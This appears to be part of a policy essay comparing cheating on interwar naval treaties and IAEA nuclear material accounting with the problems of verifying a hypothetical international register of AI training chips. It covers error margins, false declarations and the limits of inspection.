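The Washington Treaty limited the size of a cruiser but not the number a navy could build. Navies that were barred from starting new battleships designed cruisers up to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, much as Nvidia later designed chips to fit American export rules. By 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a cruiser race. In the London Treaty of 1930 they and Japan accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not.

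Japan also used the definitions to design ships that would not count towards its limits. A carrier counted towards the Washington total only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the Ryujo at about 8,000. The London Treaty counted carriers of every size, but it exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan then built torpedo boats of just over 500 tons and armed them so heavily that they were unstable. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing about 100 men.

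The United States relied on a disputed reading of the treaty for its carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers. The treaty allowed two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. A separate clause let a power add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to "existing tonnage" when it rebuilt a ship it had kept. The US Navy applied this allowance to the two conversions, which displaced about 36,000 tons each, and kept listing them at 33,000 tons with a note about the allowance. The reading is disputed because the clause covered rebuilding, and the two ships had never been finished.

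The reading also affected the American total. At 33,000 tons each, the two ships left 69,000 tons of the carrier allowance, which the navy planned to divide among five carriers of 13,800 tons. At 36,000 tons each, they would have left only 63,000, enough for four.

### False declarations

Other ships exceeded their declared weight with no such argument to support them:

| Ship | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
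|---|---|---|---|
| Gorizia, Italian heavy cruiser | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |
| Mogami, Japanese cruiser | 8,500 | about 11,200 after alterations | 32% |
| Bismarck, German battleship | 35,000 | about 41,000 | 17% |

The Gorizia's actual tonnage comes from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. The ship was one of four Zara-class cruisers, whose armour was too heavy for them to stay within the 10,000-ton limit. American designers were cautious and built the heavy cruiser Pensacola about 900 tons under the limit. Italy's cheating and the Americans' caution together made the Gorizia about 28% heavier than the Pensacola, which was supposed to be its equal.

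Japan gained more ships by giving a false figure for their tonnage. Under the London Treaty it had about 51,000 tons left for cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches. It planned four ships of the Mogami class at 8,500 tons and two others at 8,450, a total of 50,900. At 11,200 tons each, only four would have fitted. Some of the excess was probably unplanned, because Japan had to strengthen the hulls and widen them for stability after storms and trials exposed weaknesses. But the designers had been working to about 9,500 tons from the start. Japan also designed the ships so that it could later replace their guns with 8-inch ones, and did so once the treaty had lapsed.

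Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty, but in the Anglo-German agreement of 1935 it promised to keep its fleet no larger than 35% of Britain's. In 1937 it formally accepted a 35,000-ton limit on battleships. The Bismarck was already under construction, and Germany declared it at exactly 35,000 tons.

### What foreign governments knew

The powers relied on naval attachés, spies and travellers to check one another's figures. An observer could estimate a ship's length and beam fairly well, but estimating its weight also required knowing how deep it sat in the water. A hull of the Gorizia's length and beam sinks by roughly a centimetre for every 27 tonnes added. Its excess over the treaty limit, about 1,710 tonnes, would lower it by about 63 centimetres. The difference between its standard and full loads, 2,660 tonnes, would lower it by nearly a metre, so an observer on the quayside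 could not tell whether it sat low because of extra armour or extra fuel.

Britain was able to examine the Gorizia more closely in 1936, when an explosion damaged the ship and it went to the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. The British found that it was well over the limit. According to Eger (2021), in *Warship Wednesday, July 21, 2021*, the finding went up the chain of command, but the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, did not raise it with Rome. Britain was trying to repair relations after Italy's conquest of Abyssinia and wanted Italy to join a new naval treaty, so it had little to gain from a dispute over 1,700 excess tons.

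British experts also doubted the published figures for the Mogami. The Royal Navy's chief designer is supposed to have said, on seeing them, that the Japanese were either building ships out of cardboard or lying. But the Admiralty largely believed Germany's figure for the Bismarck. Some officers took the ship's broad beam and shallow declared draught as a sign that Germany meant it for the Baltic.

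Even a government certain of a breach had few good options. Proving the breach might have required it to reveal how it knew, and there was no tribunal to hear the case. Its main remedy was to declare itself free of the treaty and build more ships, but it had signed the treaty to avoid that expense.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study concludes that the naval treaties "appear to have been honored by their signatories", although it mentions the charge at the Nuremberg trials that Germany had built oversized battleships. The tonnages above contradict that conclusion. The study also finds that treaties with elaborate inspection had more detected violations than those that relied on good faith. It attributes this to the victors of the First World War having imposed the inspected treaties on the losers. That is probably part of the explanation, but inspectors also find violations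 that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the naval treaties' clean record partly reflected how little anyone had checked.

### Escalator clauses and Japan's withdrawal

Because France and Italy stayed outside the 1930 limits on smaller warships, the London Treaty included an "escalator clause". If a party believed that new construction by an outsider threatened its security, it could exceed its limits after telling the others how much extra tonnage it needed and why. The others could then increase theirs in proportion. The clause let Britain respond to European construction without leaving the treaty, but doing so would also allow Japan to build more. Britain did not use it against French and Italian construction, for fear of upsetting the balance with Japan and the United States.

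Japan's navy had resented its lower ratio since 1922, and the 1930 treaty made the dispute much worse. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi's government accepted the treaty over the naval staff's objections, and an ultranationalist shot him that November. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Japanese public came to see the ratio as a claim of national and racial superiority. The Metre Convention gave every member the same metre, so it could not cause this kind of offence.

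In talks in 1934, Japan demanded equal limits, which Britain and the United States refused. On 29 December, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty. The treaty ran until at least the end of 1936 and required two years' notice, so Japan gave notice two days before the deadline for ending it then. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five. In January 1936, Japan walked out of the conference meant to produce a replacement.

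The notice period gave the other powers time to prepare, and Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. Japan also used the time. It had asked its designers for a giant battleship before giving notice, and had scheduled many smaller ships for completion in 1937.

Britain, the United States and France signed a second London Treaty in 1936. It dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept those on the size of each ship, and required parties to exchange details of new ships at least four months before laying their keels. It also contained broader escalator clauses. The text held by the National Library of New Zealand limited battleship guns to 14 inches, unless one of the Washington powers failed to accept that limit. Japan refused it in 1937, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The United States switched its new battleships to 16-inch guns, but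 Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns in compliance with the original limit and kept them to avoid delay.

In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan declined to say. The three then used the escalator clause and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan was by then building the Yamato, which displaced about 63,000 tons. The clause had worked as its drafters intended, but because nobody outside Japan knew the Yamato's size, the new limit was far too low to match it.

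### Did the treaties delay a race or divert it?

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presents the interwar treaties as an example of the mutual benefits of naval arms control. The best evidence for this view is the drop in battleship construction. The United States alone cancelled six battleships and four battlecruisers, which would have displaced more than 430,000 tons in total. After Britain started its two permitted ships in 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan laid down no more battleships until 1937.

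Legion Magazine's *Weasel words, workarounds and loopholes*, by contrast, calls the Washington agreement something of a farce. Cruiser building did increase because battleship building had stopped, and some cruisers were heavier than their owners admitted. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) reports that the historians Harold and Margaret Sprout credited the treaty with preventing a naval race but criticised it for fostering illusions and failing to police compliance.

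The hidden tonnage was small compared with the tonnage the treaties saved. The Zara class, the Mogami class and Germany's two largest battleships exceeded their declared weights by a combined 30,000 tons or so. Eight earlier Japanese heavy cruisers reportedly exceeded theirs by up to 3,000 tons each, which could bring the total to about 55,000 tons, an eighth of the tonnage the United States cancelled. Japan ended the system openly, not through false declarations, and did so for political reasons that better measurement would not have removed.

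But Japan benefited more from the delay than Britain and the United States did. Japan built up to its limits in every class, while the other two stayed below theirs in smaller warships for years. The Washington Treaty also barred Britain and the United States from building new bases in much of the western Pacific, so Japan was stronger near home than the tonnage ratio suggests. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study argues that the treaties did not cause America's reluctance to build, and that Japan might have gone further ahead without them. That is plausible for the years when Congress would not pay for ships, though Japan could not have matched the United States for long in an unrestricted building race.

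Britain also lost much of its capacity to build warships, because many of the firms that made heavy guns and armour had so few orders that they closed or merged. When rearmament began, Britain had to buy some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

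## Nuclear material accounting

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, have the right to measure other countries' nuclear material, whereas no foreign inspector had the right to weigh a treaty cruiser. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA verify that nobody is using their civilian uranium or plutonium to build weapons. The IAEA calls this system of records, inspections and measurements "safeguards".

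### The material balance

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a running account of its material, stops from time to time to measure what is there, and compares the two. The IAEA's glossary calls the difference "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 560 kg at the end. It should have 600 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. A thief may have taken the missing plutonium, or the state may have diverted it to a weapons programme. It may also be stuck inside the equipment, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. IAEA inspectors repeat some of the operator's measurements in case the operator has falsified them.

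The IAEA judges how large a loss matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb after allowing for waste. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, because a state with everything else ready could turn it into bomb parts in one to three weeks. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the significant quantity for plutonium should be 1 kg.

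### What a 1% error can hide

Measuring plutonium is hardest at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Even with nothing missing, the MUF of such a plant will vary around zero. Inspectors who want false alarms in no more than 5% of cases have to set the alarm at about 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. For a real loss to trigger the alarm 95% of the time, it has to exceed that level by another 1.65 standard errors:

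(1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. If the state took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%, so the test would be nearly useless for detecting the theft of one bomb's worth.

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar calculation in 1990 for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant and got 246 kg. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, found that the IAEA's assumed error for reprocessing plants was still 1% in 2001. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, add that the IAEA had once responded by adopting a looser goal that existing instruments could meet.

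Inspectors could lower the alarm level, but this would cause more false alarms, and operators who get too many may ignore them or switch the system off. Investigating an alarm can also take years. At a Japanese fuel factory in Tokai, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator said the plutonium was stuck in its equipment and measured it there with an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. The IAEA therefore couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity, and wanted the operator to cut the equipment open. According to Lyman, the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement. By November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

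Britain's Sellafield site reported 29.6 kg of plutonium missing in 2005. The Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* reported that the authorities called this an accounting issue "within international standards". They were probably right, but those standards allowed enough plutonium for three bombs to go unaccounted for.

### Seals, cameras and frequent inventories

The IAEA makes up for weak measurements partly by monitoring the routes through which nuclear material could leave a plant. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on tanks and containers, and cameras record the movement of used fuel. A plant has too many pipes, pumps and valves for cameras to cover everything, so inspectors also check its design for hidden outlets. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the IAEA used to receive a plant's design only six months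 before the plant opened, when construction was already finished, and that the agency learned to get involved while changes were still possible.

Independent records also make it harder to hide the removal of nuclear material. When the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969, its inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied down the results. Later, at a plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, they followed the charts from 25 tanks. To hide a removal, the operator would have had to falsify many of the charts consistently, which Ehinger and Johnson think would have taken great effort.

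More frequent inventories reduce the uncertainty because less material passes through between counts. If the 8,000 kg plant runs 50 weeks a year, it processes 160 kg a week. With weekly inventories, a 1% error is 1.6 kg, and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5.3 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate much of the material while it is still moving through the pipes.

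A thief could still take 160 grams a week and have 8 kg after 50 weeks. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel. The uncertainty for the year is then 1.6 × √50, or about 11 kg, and inspectors could detect a loss of 37 kg or more. But an instrument that always reads 1% too high makes the same error every week, and after 50 weeks the total error is 80 kg again.

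Frequent accounting also failed a practical test at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield. Its operator said in 2001 that the accounting system was fully working, but a pipe later leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Still, the first warning came from the plant's accounts rather than its safety alarms.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had been visiting for years, in buildings they had not entered. Better measurements of the declared uranium would not have exposed the programme, because it used material that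 Iraq had not declared.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in 1990. The inspectors could date the separation from samples because one isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, about 5% in the first year and 14% after three years. Separation removes the americium already present, so the amount that has built up since shows when it took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, so its declaration was false. The inspectors couldn't determine from the samples whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

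In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that seemed, from American satellite photographs, to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal in June, and a deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994. The deal broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA had discovered the false declaration within months, but it could not make North Korea open the sites or stay in the treaty.

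### The Additional Protocol

The two cases led the IAEA to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing ones. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs, since particles too small to see can reveal past enrichment or reprocessing.

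The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and whether a country has adopted it affects what the IAEA can conclude. According to figures from the early 2020s reported by Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries and was still looking into possible undeclared activity in another 60. For 45 countries without the protocol, it could conclude only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

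Even with these powers, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the agency might not find every secret site, according to Lyman. The IAEA still reduces some inspections of declared plants once it concludes that a country has no hidden ones. Kuperman and colleagues object that this conclusion may be wrong, and that a state could send diverted material to a second country for processing.

### The same arithmetic for chips

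Assume that the world has ten million H100-equivalents and that a register of them is wrong by 1%. The error is 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), they deliver:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about two-thirds of the compute used to train Grok 4, and 34 times the European threshold. A small percentage error in compute accounting could therefore hide a very large training run, just as one in nuclear accounting could hide enough plutonium for many bombs.

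But the errors have different causes. Dissolved plutonium has to be measured, whereas each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. For countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero and investigates any other result. Inspectors of a chip register could do the same, and they wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

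The number of checks depends on how many missing chips matter. A compute treaty could define its own significant quantity as the number of H100s that could reach its training limit in 100 days:

| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Share of ten million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.003% | 102,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.03% | 10,200 |
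| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 3% | 100 |

Even 102,000 checks might be feasible if chips could transmit their IDs electronically. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a small team with a list would be enough.

A cheater could adapt several tricks from the IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion. It could borrow chips from another site during an inspection, so inspectors would have to visit several sites at once. It could also report working chips as scrapped. If it reported 5% of the fleet, or 500,000 chips, as scrapped every year, and a fifth of them still worked, it would hide 100,000 chips a year. To check these reports, inspectors would need to see the broken chips.

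Random checks also can't find chips that were never on the register, the same problem the IAEA had in Iraq. More than a fifth of frontier AI chips have owners that analysts cannot trace, so a register would start with a gap far above 1%.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium-239, the main weapons isotope, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so an error in an old inventory remains dangerous indefinitely. A hidden stock of chips loses value as it ages, but better training methods would counteract this by reducing the number of chips that counts as a significant quantity. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, the table's figure of 290 chips would fall to about 100 after one year and 30 after two.

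Civilian use makes chips harder to inspect than nuclear material. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 plants worldwide that enriched uranium, separated plutonium or made plutonium fuel, few enough for inspectors to know each one well. Civilian enrichment plants typically enrich uranium until about 4% of it is the isotope that bombs need. Uranium below 20% is considered unsuitable for weapons, so an inspector can measure how far a sample is from weapons use. No measurement of a chip will show whether it is meant for a chatbot or a forbidden training run. A chip can switch between the two in minutes, so inspectors would also need some of the methods proposed for checking work inside data centres.

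Chips also emit no radiation. North Korea's plutonium carried evidence of when it was separated, but a chip keeps no comparable physical trace of the calculations it has finished.

Inspectors would have more time to detect hidden chips than stolen plutonium. Stolen plutonium could become bomb parts in weeks, but 100,000 hidden H100s would need nearly five months to match Grok 4's training compute. Inspectors who took inventory every three months could find the chips missing before the training run finished. Once it had finished, seizing the chips would achieve little, because the owner could already have copied the model elsewhere.

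### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Sastry and colleagues list an international chip registry, which such an agency could run, among several options that not every author endorses.

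Supporters of a permanent agency can point out that it develops skills that governments would struggle to assemble during a crisis. In 1969, IAEA inspectors were copying down an operator's readings, and by 1992 they were able to use chemical traces to expose a false declaration. Their findings also carried more weight with other governments than an American accusation would have. An AI agency could likewise start by receiving reports and gain powers later.

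The same history is a reason for doubt, because the Additional Protocol came 40 years after the IAEA's founding and followed a failure that a war had exposed. AI developers would be far ahead of an agency that improved that slowly. An AI agency could ask from the beginning for powers to search for undeclared sites, but governments might then refuse to join.

The NPT's separate rules for nuclear-weapon states would also be a poor model. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, the IAEA checked only selected facilities under voluntary agreements. An AI agency with a similar exemption would leave most of the world's compute unchecked. Without the exemption, it would need to inspect the two most powerful countries more closely than the IAEA ever has. The IAEA also refers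 serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

Inspections can also expose secrets. Brazil had given up its weapons programme, but in 2004 it hid large parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect its technology, and allowed a visit only after months of negotiation. AI companies would have similar worries about their code and model weights. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better analysis makes the problem worse, because it lets inspectors detect more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same data.

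Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked because each side accepted that it could not escape destruction by the other. A country that expected AI to give it a lasting monopoly would have no such reason for restraint, however good the inspectors were. He therefore considers a more modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat would check the declarations against chip records. Neither would have to stop training. This could appeal to both if neither expected a lead to last, but a country confident of winning would give up the advantage of surprise by declaring its runs.

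The two sides would also have to agree on how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number was a scientific result. The governments failed to agree and signed a treaty that left underground tests legal.
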